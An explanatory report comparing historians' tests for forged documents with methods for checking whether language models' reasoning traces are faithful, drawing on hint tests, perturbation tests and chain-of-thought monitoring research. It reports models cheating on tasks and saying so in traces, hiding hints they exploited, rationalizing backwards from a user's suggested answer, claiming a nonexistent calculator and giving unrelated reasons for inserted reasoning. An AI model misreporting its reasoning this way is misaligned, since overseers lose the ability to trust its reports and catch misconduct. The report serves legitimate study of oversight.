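# Can historians' tests for forged documents show whether an AI's stated reasoning is faithful?

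## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and the historian's tests

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes as its reasoning before or while it answers. Many models now write these traces, and developers, safety researchers and ordinary users read them to judge why a model answered as it did. A trace is faithful if it correctly represents the process that produced the answer, but a model can reach an answer one way and describe another. Historians face a similar problem with charters, letters and chronicles, some of which are forged, and over several centuries they have developed tests to tell forgeries from genuine records. Four of these tests (internal consistency, anachronism, provenance and corroboration) have counterparts for reasoning traces, and experiments on language models give some idea of how well each counterpart works.

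### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A simple procedure adds one of the likely candidates to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers it receives to compute new numbers, called activations, for the layers above it. The model generates the tokens of a reasoning trace in the same way as the tokens of an answer.

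Barez, Wu and colleagues give a typical example of a reasoning trace in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the sum of the sides, that the hypotenuse is missing, that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm. Each line becomes input for the lines after it, so the 13 is already available when the model adds up the sides.

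This makes the trace part of the computation, at least on hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a single run. A result that emerges in a late layer can reach an early one only through a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves the model as working memory. On easier problems, the model doesn't need the text. It may compute the answer entirely in its activations and still write a trace because training has given it a tendency to do so, in which case the text need not match the computation.

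Korbak and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, want developers to use traces for oversight. An automated monitor would read a model's trace as it works and flag anything suspicious, so that a person could review it or a safer action could be substituted. They point out that models which cheated or sabotaged a task in experiments often said so in their traces, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Evaluators have also used traces to notice that a test was faulty, or that a model had recognised it as a test. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can leave out reasoning that mattered, and that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

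Other researchers have been less cautious. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 presented the trace as a way of interpreting the model. The count was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems, fields in which a false account of a decision could do a lot of harm.

### Faithful, correct and plausible

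The usual definition of faithfulness predates today's reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They were writing about explanations of language-processing software in general, many of which were "heat-maps" that highlighted the supposedly important words of an input, rather than text. Faithfulness is distinct from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and from correctness, which concerns the answer rather than the account of how the model got there.

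A model can give a correct answer and a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. The researchers traced the computation through the model's activations and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95 without carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but learned to do sums by a separate process, so the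 two need not agree.

A model can also give a wrong answer with a faithful trace. Suppose it adds column by column, forgets the carry, writes down each step and arrives at 85. Barez and colleagues would not call this trace faithful, because they require sound reasoning as well as an accurate report. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense requires only the accurate report. It is more useful for finding out why a model answered as it did, since a trace that accurately records a mistake shows where the answer came from. "Faithful" has this narrower sense in the rest of this report.

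Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only report whether it convinces them. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. They worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

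The argument holds for a reader's impressions, but it does not rule out every kind of reading. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, the model had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. Anyone who knew that could tell that this part of the account was false without understanding the model's workings. The reader needs a fact from outside the text to check it against, and much of the historian's craft is finding such facts.

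Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic who looks long enough will find a case where it departs from the real process. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. For traces, the question is often whether the text is accurate on one point, such as whether the model took its answer from a suggestion in the prompt.

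### Post-hoc rationalization

The model gave its account of 36 + 59 after the answer, in reply to a question, so it was clearly not the working itself. A trace written before the answer is easier to mistake for the working. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, this time adding that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards: it took the 4 from the prompt, divided it by the 5 it would later multiply by, and wrote down the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested a different answer, the steps changed to arrive at that one. In an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, changing the suggestion made no difference, and the activations showed the model taking the square root of 64, as its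 trace stated.

A backward-running trace is a post-hoc rationalization, meaning that it justifies an answer already settled by other means (a pre-committed answer). Researchers have not settled on standard terms. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses "motivated reasoning" for traces that argue towards a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and adds that such traces waste computing time because the extra text doesn't improve the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers". These terms need not imply an intention to deceive. Some unfaithful traces are not rationalizations. In the calculator example, the false report seems to have accompanied a guess, with no answer fixed beforehand.

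These cases are good evidence that this happens, because when the researchers suppressed the parts of the computation they had identified, the output shifted as their account predicted. It is harder to generalise from them, since the researchers picked examples where their method had succeeded, and they report that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas modern traces run to thousands of words. Most people who have to decide whether to believe a trace will have little besides the text and some knowledge of the circumstances, which is roughly what a historian starts with.

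### External and internal criticism

Scholars exposed forgeries long before anyone wrote a manual on how to do it. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, an introduction to the study of archival documents, recounts how Lorenzo Valla showed in the fifteenth century that the Donation of Constantine, supposedly a grant from the emperor to Pope Silvester, was a fake. Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, explain the mature method to students. They start from the fact that historians cannot observe past events and have only the documents those events left. They compare the historian to a chemist who knows about a series of experiments only from what his laboratory assistant tells him.

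Their method has two stages. In external criticism, they ask who made a record, when and where, and whether the text has survived in its original state. In internal criticism, they ask what the record says and whether to believe it, by working out what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he had good grounds for believing it. The division matters because a record can be authentic, meaning it is what it claims to be, and still be unreliable about the facts.

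The four tests are these:

- Internal consistency: do the parts of the record agree with one another, in content and in manner?
- Anachronism: does the record contain anything that nobody could have known, or that did not yet exist, at its claimed date?
- Provenance: how did the record come to be made, for what purpose, and through whose hands did it pass?
- Corroboration: does evidence that does not derive from the record support it?

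Langlois and Seignobos treat checks for internal consistency as part of external criticism, despite the similar name of internal criticism. They look for contradictions, gaps and changes of style to find out whether a second writer has added to a text. All four tests appear in their chapter on authorship, and they are needed because a forger takes care over appearances. Langlois and Seignobos mention a man named Vrain-Lucas, who offered a collector autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene, signed with flourishes, and the collector believed they were real. They say that a precise attribution gives only a presumption of authorship. A tidy series of numbered steps at the start of a model's answer likewise gives only a presumption that the model reasoned that way.

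### When a test is informative

Each of the four tests is informative only if fabricated records fail it more often than genuine ones do. Suppose that 40 out of 100 fabricated traces contain a contradiction, and so do 40 out of 100 faithful ones. Finding a contradiction is then no evidence that a trace is fabricated. If only 5 of the faithful traces contain one, a contradiction is considerable evidence of fabrication, and the ratio of the two rates (the likelihood ratio) measures its strength. Even then, 60 of the fabricated traces would pass the test.

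Historians learned from a mistake that to call a feature suspicious, they have to know how often it appears in records that are above suspicion. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published rigorous principles for judging old parchments and applied them to the charters of the Frankish kings. By Duranti's account, he wrongly condemned a charter of Dagobert I and so cast doubt on all the charters of the Merovingian dynasty, most of which were in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with a treatise that sorted about two hundred documents into classes and compared their materials, ink, script, wording and seals. Langlois and Seignobos likewise ask for comparison with documents whose authorship is certain.

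For this reason, a test's good record with parchments does not carry over to reasoning traces. Langlois and Seignobos observe that most forgers gave themselves away through ignorance, by letting slip a modern word or phrase. A model that composes a justification has no foreign period to imitate, and the same system writes both faithful and unfaithful traces in the same style, often within the same minute. Some of the clues that expose a human forger may therefore be missing, and others may be common in faithful traces too. Only experiments can show how often each clue appears in either kind. The experimenter's great advantage over the historian is being able to run the model again under altered conditions. Researchers already do this in hint tests, where they plant a cue in the prompt, and in perturbation tests, where they alter the trace. The disadvantage, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified,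 is that there is no archive of traces that everyone agrees are faithful, whereas Mabillon could start from charters that scholars accepted as genuine.

Searches in December 2026 found no published study that applies the historians' four tests, as a set, to reasoning traces, but they did find some related work. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) examines five benchmarks of how well language models handle history, but does not examine reasoning traces. The Critical AI Literacy Team's *Understanding AI as a Historical Source* (2024) is an exercise that teaches historians to evaluate AI output as they would any other source. *Knowledge Graphs Generation from Cultural Heritage Texts* (2025) uses a language model to extract from scholarly writing the evidence that experts give for or against a document's authenticity.

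The comparison joins two literatures that developed separately. Historians' experience of forgery comes from human forgers, while AI researchers mostly designed their experiments on reasoning traces to answer other questions. Treating an experiment as a test for anachronism or corroboration is therefore a matter of interpretation, and each match has to be justified separately.

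## What it would mean for a reasoning trace to be forged

The case for borrowing historians' tests is an argument from analogy:

1. A forged record misstates its own origin.
2. An unfaithful trace misstates the origin of an answer.
3. So tests that expose forged records should help to expose unfaithful traces.

Both premises are roughly right, but they concern different things. A forged charter is false about its own origin, while an unfaithful trace is false about how the model reached its answer. Such a trace may still be what it appears to be, which is text that the model wrote. Whether the conclusion still holds depends on what historians count as forgery and on the ways traces can be unfaithful.

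### What a forged record gets wrong

Duranti distinguishes three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority's guarantee lets it serve as evidence on its own. It is diplomatically authentic if it follows the writing practice of the time and place stated in it and bears the name of a person competent to issue it. The term comes from diplomatics, the study of the form and making of documents. A document is historically authentic if the events it attests to took place, or if the information in it is true.

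A document can have any one of these without the others. If a registry follows all its rules but enters the wrong date of birth on a certificate, the certificate is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. The opposite happened in the Middle Ages, when fires and invasions destroyed many documents. Owners could not prove their rights without them, so they wrote replacements with the same contents. The seals and signatures were counterfeit, and the wording did not fully match the practice of the supposed date, but the information was true.

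The first premise is therefore correct but narrow. Calling a charter forged is a claim about who made it and when, and its contents may still be entirely accurate.

Of Duranti's three kinds of authenticity, historical authenticity corresponds to faithfulness. A reader of a trace mostly wants to know whether it gives a true account of how the answer arose. A developer could supply something like legal authenticity by signing its logs, so that nobody could alter a trace unnoticed. But a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out about signed records of how a text came to be written. Diplomatic authenticity does not establish this either, because models have learned in training what written reasoning looks like and can easily produce the right form whether or not the account is true.

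### What counts as the origin of an answer

The second premise needs a definition of where an answer comes from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this using the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). Reasoning is faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace (P → C → A), and unfaithful when the prompt also influences the answer directly (P → A). A trace is faithful only if it contains the information relevant to the answer, no shortcut bypasses it, and it helps cause the answer.

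This definition works well for a model that settles on an answer and then writes steps for show. It works less well for the cosine example from Lindsey and colleagues, where the model got its 0.8 by working backwards from the user's suggestion. The final answer may have depended on the written steps, but the trace still misstates where the 0.8 came from. Barez and colleagues cover such cases by requiring a trace to be complete, meaning it must disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion, though not every internal computation.

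### Authentic text, doubtful account

The main objection to the analogy is that a trace is nearly always authentic, meaning that the model wrote it at the logged time and nobody altered it afterwards. Its reliability is in doubt, and even a good test of authorship cannot settle that. Langlois and Seignobos warn in *Introduction to the Study of History* that the word "authentic" inspires a respect that inclines readers to accept a document's contents without discussion.

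Duranti's later article *Reliability and Authenticity* explains why a record can be authentic without being reliable. People can treat a reliable record as the fact it reports. If a certificate of citizenship is reliable, for example, they can accept that the person is a citizen. Proof that nobody has tampered with a record doesn't make it more reliable than it was when its author finished it. If someone wrote an e-mail under no particular procedure, it doesn't become reliable when someone else seals it electronically.

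According to Duranti, users of a record need to know that its author worked under controlled conditions, wrote within a reasonable time of the facts, was competent to report them, and had a duty or interest in being accurate. A trace meets the condition on timing, since the model writes it while producing the answer, but it does badly on the others. No procedure forces the text to match the computation, and the model that misreported how it had added 36 and 59 was not competent to describe its own arithmetic.

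Some traces are inauthentic in the strict sense. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three openly available models. When one prompt asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, they inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein, either because he was human and the model hated humans or because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The models continued from the inserted text as though they had written it. A log of such a run contains an interpolation, a classic problem of external criticism, but producing one takes deliberate interference.

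### The backdated record and the memoir

Two other kinds of historical record resemble an unfaithful trace more closely than a forged charter does. One is the backdated record, such as a minute that its named author wrote after the event but dated earlier. Its contents may be accurate, and only the date is false. A post-hoc rationalization is similar, because its position before the answer falsely implies that the model had not yet settled on the answer when it wrote the steps. The analogy with forgery therefore partly holds, since such a trace is misleading about when it originated, and the test for anachronism applies to it directly.

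A delay between an act and its record need not be fraudulent. Duranti tells how Julius Ficker, a nineteenth-century scholar, noticed that the dates of some documents did not fit the places where their authors had issued them. He separated the moment of the legal act from the moment of its documentation, so the mismatch did not have to mean that the documents were fakes. An official could well have written up a grant some time after the ruler made it. In the same way, a model may settle on an answer early and then write out a sound argument for it. The argument can still help check the answer, and it misleads only a reader who thinks it shows how the model found the answer.

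The other close parallel is the self-serving memoir, which really is by its named author but may not be truthful. Langlois and Seignobos want historians to be especially distrustful of memoirs, even though they look like contemporary testimony. For any witness, they ask one set of questions about good faith, to learn whether he was in a situation that inclines people to lie, and another about accuracy, to learn whether he was in one that leads people into mistakes. They don't accept style as evidence that an account is true. They consider the "accent of sincerity" an illusion, since a practised liar will sound more sincere than a hesitant man telling the truth, and they think abundant detail shows only that the author had imagination.

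Several of the situations they list have plausible counterparts in a model:

- An author who must follow a set form will report that everything went according to the form. Minutes of meetings often misstate the hour or the names of those present for this reason.
- An author who has to fill in a blank form about something that does not interest him will infer or invent the details.
- An author who is answering a question will tend to shape his account to the question, which somebody ignorant of the facts wrote.
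- An author who wants to please his public will express what that public finds proper.

A model being trained to write tidy steps for readers who prefer them is in something like all four situations. Other items on the list, such as vanity and party loyalty, assume a person with feelings about his own standing, and applying them to a model would require separate evidence.

A deeper difficulty with borrowing historians' tests is that they rely on assumptions about the human mind. Langlois and Seignobos admit that a historian cannot observe an author's mental operations, so they use general knowledge of how people behave, on the ground that the necessary processes of the human mind are universal. Nobody can assume that a language model shares those processes, so the corresponding list of causes of error has to come from experiments on models. A reader of traces also wants to know about the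 model's workings themselves, whereas a historian usually wants to know about a battle or a treaty and cares about the author's mind only because the facts passed through it.

The memoir is also a poor match because it cannot change the battle it describes. Duranti observes that a document may express an existing fact or bring one about, as a deed does. In the experiments of Hao and colleagues, the inserted sentences changed the answers. DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item (Einstein, in the example) in 99.7% of its lists without them, 26.4% with the hostile sentence and 43.6% with the milder one. For two versions of Qwen3, the figure fell from above 99% to between 7% and 14%. A trace can therefore work partly as a deed and partly as a memoir, in proportions that may vary from step to step.

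The verdict "forged" is too coarse for a whole trace. Langlois and Seignobos insist that a document consists of many independent statements, some of which may be false while others are true, and that the critic must examine each separately. In a record of a sale, for instance, they would judge the date, the seller and the price one by one. A reader of a trace can likewise accept the arithmetic in a step but doubt the implied claim about where its starting figure came from.

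The analogy therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it first suggested. Historians' methods for detecting false dates should help to find cases where the model reached its answer before writing the reasoning, and their methods for questioning witnesses should help with other kinds of unfaithful reasoning. Tests of authorship matter only where someone other than the model may have written the text.

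### Intent and human confabulation

Forgery ordinarily means something deliberate, so the word may not fit the traces of models that have no intentions, or none that anyone can establish. But historians' methods depend on intent less than the word suggests. Duranti counts an element of a document as false whether it is untrue by design, by negligence, or by accident despite reasonable care. Langlois and Seignobos say that if an author has given inexact information, it makes no difference to the critic whether he meant to.

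People also misreport the causes of their own choices without any wish to deceive. Patients with certain brain lesions confabulate, giving coherent, confident and false explanations of their behaviour. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws a parallel between these patients and language models, and stresses that the patients are not lying, because they believe what they say. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people do something similar. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it had played a part.

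Nisbett and Wilson propose that people give such answers by applying shared theories about what usually causes what, rather than by remembering the process. The weave of a stocking seems a sensible reason for liking it, while its place on a table does not. In support, they found that outsiders who read only a description of an experiment predicted much the same causes as the participants had reported. The false accounts were regular and sounded reasonable. As with the model's imaginary calculator, exposing them required a fact from outside the text, in this case the researchers' knowledge of how choices varied with position.

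These studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and the factor under study was often only one cause among several. They also asked for explanations seconds or minutes after the event, and they allow that people might do better if interrupted during the process. A reasoning trace written before the answer is closer to that untested condition. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because it was perhaps the most cited work in the recent history of consciousness studies, but no empirical research programme had continued it.

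The follow-up questions in the study by Hao and colleagues match the human experiments more closely. After inserting one of the sentences into a model's reasoning, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the missing item. With the hostile sentence, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the inserted reasoning 5.1% of the time, the larger Qwen3 model 17.9% and the smaller one 1.0%. With the milder sentence, the rates were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. When the models did not acknowledge it, they tended to give unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The study defined acknowledgement strictly, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

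The gap between the hostile and the milder sentence is hard to explain by lack of access alone, since the models were in the same position to report both. Hao and colleagues also found strong activity along directions in the models' activations that they associate with deception and flattery. That suggests a systematic cause, but it doesn't show that a model chose its explanation to mislead.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give a stricter test of intent that avoids the question of whether machines have minds. They call deception "strategic" only where there is evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. They call misleading output "behavioral" when it arises as a side effect of training, and they put unfaithful chains of thought in this category by default because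 training rewarded explanations that sounded plausible. Either kind of deception could produce the same sentence, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the text.

Intent matters to how long a test will keep working, though not to whether a single trace is accurate. A confabulated account contains whatever clues its origin happens to leave, but a system that chooses its words to mislead, and has information about the tests, may omit those clues, as a skilled forger would.

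### Running the event again

Researchers can rerun a model many times with one condition changed, which historians cannot do with a past event. Hao and colleagues gave three models the same 50 prompts, running each prompt 100 times without an inserted sentence and 100 times with each kind of inserted sentence, for 45,000 runs in all.

Repetition also weakens an old objection to the work on human confabulation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Smith and Miller's 1978 complaint that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which cannot establish what any one person could access. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, participants memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the target word (here "Tide")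 from 10% to 20%. About half of those who gave the target would presumably have given it anyway, so a participant who said that the word pair had nothing to do with his answer might have been right. Nobody could wipe his memory and ask him again without the cue.

A researcher can start a model afresh for each trial. DeepSeek-R1 left out the expected item in 0.3% of its ordinary lists but in 73.6% of those that followed the hostile sentence, so chance would account for fewer than one in 200 of the omissions after that sentence. The difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that the sentence caused any particular one of those omissions.

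Most influences are weaker than an order to leave Einstein out. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 40% to 60%, reruns show that the hint matters in general, but not whether it decided the answer in the disputed run. Each rerun is also a new event with a new trace, and the researcher's change may alter more than he intended. Researchers also lack access to some traces. Hao and colleagues had to exclude closed models because their traces are not public.

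### Five hard cases

The distinctions between authentic and reliable, and between true contents and a true date, help with cases that "forged or genuine" would not sort.

| Case | Is the text authentic? | Is its account of the process true? | Closest historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted influence | Yes | Perhaps, as far as it goes | A memoir silent about one motive |
| True steps in a false order | Yes, except for the implied time | No | A backdated minute |
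| A sincere but wrong self-account | Yes | No | An honest witness who was mistaken |
| A summary by a second model | Only as a summary | It depends on the trace and the summariser | An unattested copy |
| A stated method that matches by luck | Yes | Yes | A correct guess in a chronicle |

**An omitted influence.** A shopper who praises a stocking's weave without mentioning that its position influenced the choice may still be reporting a real preference. Duranti would not call a document historically false for what it leaves out if what it contains is true. Barez and colleagues call a trace actively misleading when a hint in the prompt drove the answer and the trace gives other reasons. When the model took an internal shortcut, they call the trace "lossy, not false". This distinction is sensible because the stated reasons in the hint case replace the real one. Evaluations of faithfulness differ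 on whether omission counts against a trace at all. Omission is also awkward to test, because a benchmark has to specify what the model should have mentioned, and Shi and colleagues found that only 18% of 50 deception benchmarks covered it.

**True steps in a false order.** Suppose the user's suggested answer had been correct, and the model had still worked backwards from it. Every line of the resulting trace could be true, and a reader who checked the steps one at a time would then find nothing to correct. The trace would still be unfaithful, because it would present the reasoning in the wrong direction. People make the same kind of mistake. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film of a teacher with a European accent who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent and appearance, and said that these had lowered their opinion of him. Comparison with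 the warm version showed that their low opinion of him had instead made them dislike his accent and appearance.

A model's account of itself can be sincere but wrong, though for a model "sincere" can mean only that there is no evidence the text was selected to mislead. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six stages and said that in the last it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan judge the whole account to be most likely a fabrication that mimics what human writers say. In Langlois and Seignobos's terms, this is a failure of accuracy, and the trace is authentic but unreliable.

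**A summary by a second model.** This is the only one of the five that raises a question of authorship. A summary is authentic if it is labeled as a summary, but it is not an authentic trace if it is labeled as the model's reasoning. Duranti judges a copy's reliability by its completeness and the procedure that produced it, and ranks a transcription with no attestation very low. Langlois and Seignobos hold that a second-hand statement has value only so far as it reproduces its source. Even an excellent summary of an unfaithful trace therefore gives a false account of how the model reached its answer.

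**A stated method can match the real one by luck.** The account is then faithful, but it is not a reliable source, because its accuracy gives no reason to trust the next one. Comșa and Shanahan exclude such cases from their definition of introspection, which requires a causal link between the internal state and the report of it. Nisbett and Wilson found the human equivalent in an experiment on job applications. Participants' reports of what had influenced their judgement of an applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real influences. Outsiders who had never seen the application scored 0.98 by guessing, so the participants could have been accurate without self-knowledge. When participants reported what had influenced how much they liked the applicant, the correlation was −0.31.

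Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A researcher could hold traces to the same standard by giving a second model the prompt and the answer and asking it to guess the reasoning. The researcher could also change the problem so that the original model has to use a different method, then rerun it. A trace that depends on the real process should change too, while a stock description of the usual method will probably stay the same.

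## Current faithfulness evaluations and how they fail

Researchers usually evaluate faithfulness with hint tests, which check whether a model swayed by a planted cue acknowledges it in its trace, or with perturbation tests, which check whether altering the trace changes the answer. Others compare a model's answers to paired questions, or train probes to detect an answer before the model writes it. The best-known figures on unfaithful reasoning come from hint and perturbation tests, but later work has found faults in both.

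### Hint tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing cues to their prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct options in the worked examples, or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, and their traces rarely mentioned it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tried this on models trained to write long traces in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, which agrees with Langlois and Seignobos's warning that abundant detail is no sign of truth. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them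 more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. The researcher keeps the case only if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
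4. A classifier decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer in 200 cases and its traces acknowledge the hint in 150 of them, it scores 75%. Some of Young's hints presented the option as a Stanford professor's preference or as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the answer in an answer key, the answer the automated grader expected, or information obtained through unauthorised access.

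The 498 questions, drawn from two standard tests of academic knowledge, gave 10,276 cases in which one of these hints changed a model's answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the overall score was 69.7%. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted them poorly. Acknowledgement also depended heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the unauthorised information in 79.4% of their traces, the professor in 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

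DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the classifier counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. A hint test therefore doesn't measure a fixed property of a model. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect the score. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the same model 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so his scores may be a poor guide to how often a model acknowledges correct hints.

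A simple keyword count also found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user, so a reader who sees only the answer misses most of the disclosures. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out simply because nobody had asked them to list their influences in the final answer.

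The third step of the procedure assumes that the hint caused the change of answer, but this isn't always true. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. When they ran those problems once more with no hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the switches could have happened anyway. Young's design is less exposed to this error because a model is unlikely to land by chance on one particular wrong option, and because he used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But he ran each question only once without a hint, so he could not measure how often answers changed without one.

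### Classifiers that disagree

The last step requires a judgement about wording, and the score depends heavily on the classifier that makes it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 search patterns for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the traces. Passing the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote, raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

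The choice of classifier also changed which models' traces looked most honest. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the patterns and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Most of the disagreement concerned hints that applied social pressure. For the professor hint, the patterns and panel classified 97.3% of traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% as faithful. The patterns and panel found an acknowledgement that Claude Sonnet 4 did not in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in 2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.06.

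Young attributes the difference to two meanings of acknowledgement, which he calls mention and dependence. In a typical trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that the answer is indeed B. The search patterns detect the mention of the professor and classify the trace as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because the model doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer. The panel had the same instructions as Claude Sonnet 4 but never saw this trace, because traces that matched a pattern were not passed on to it. The patterns alone decided 96.8% of the cases with the professor hint.

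Young considers both readings defensible for different purposes. A mention is enough for a supervisor who wants a warning that something in the prompt may have swayed the model, but it doesn't tell someone why the model chose B. The trace presents the answer as independent analysis, even though the model chose a different option when the prompt didn't mention a professor. Such a trace resembles a memoir that admits to a meeting but denies that it made any difference. Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against. He recommends that researchers publish a range of scores from several classifiers rather than a single number.

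### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a more basic objection. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer, but they argue that such a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out.

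To support this, they ran other tests on the traces that had failed. They replaced each trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the trace had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. They also used the method from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues), which erases the content of a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the model's prediction changes. In the smallest of the three models, at least half of the traces that they could test this way contained a step whose erasure changed the prediction.

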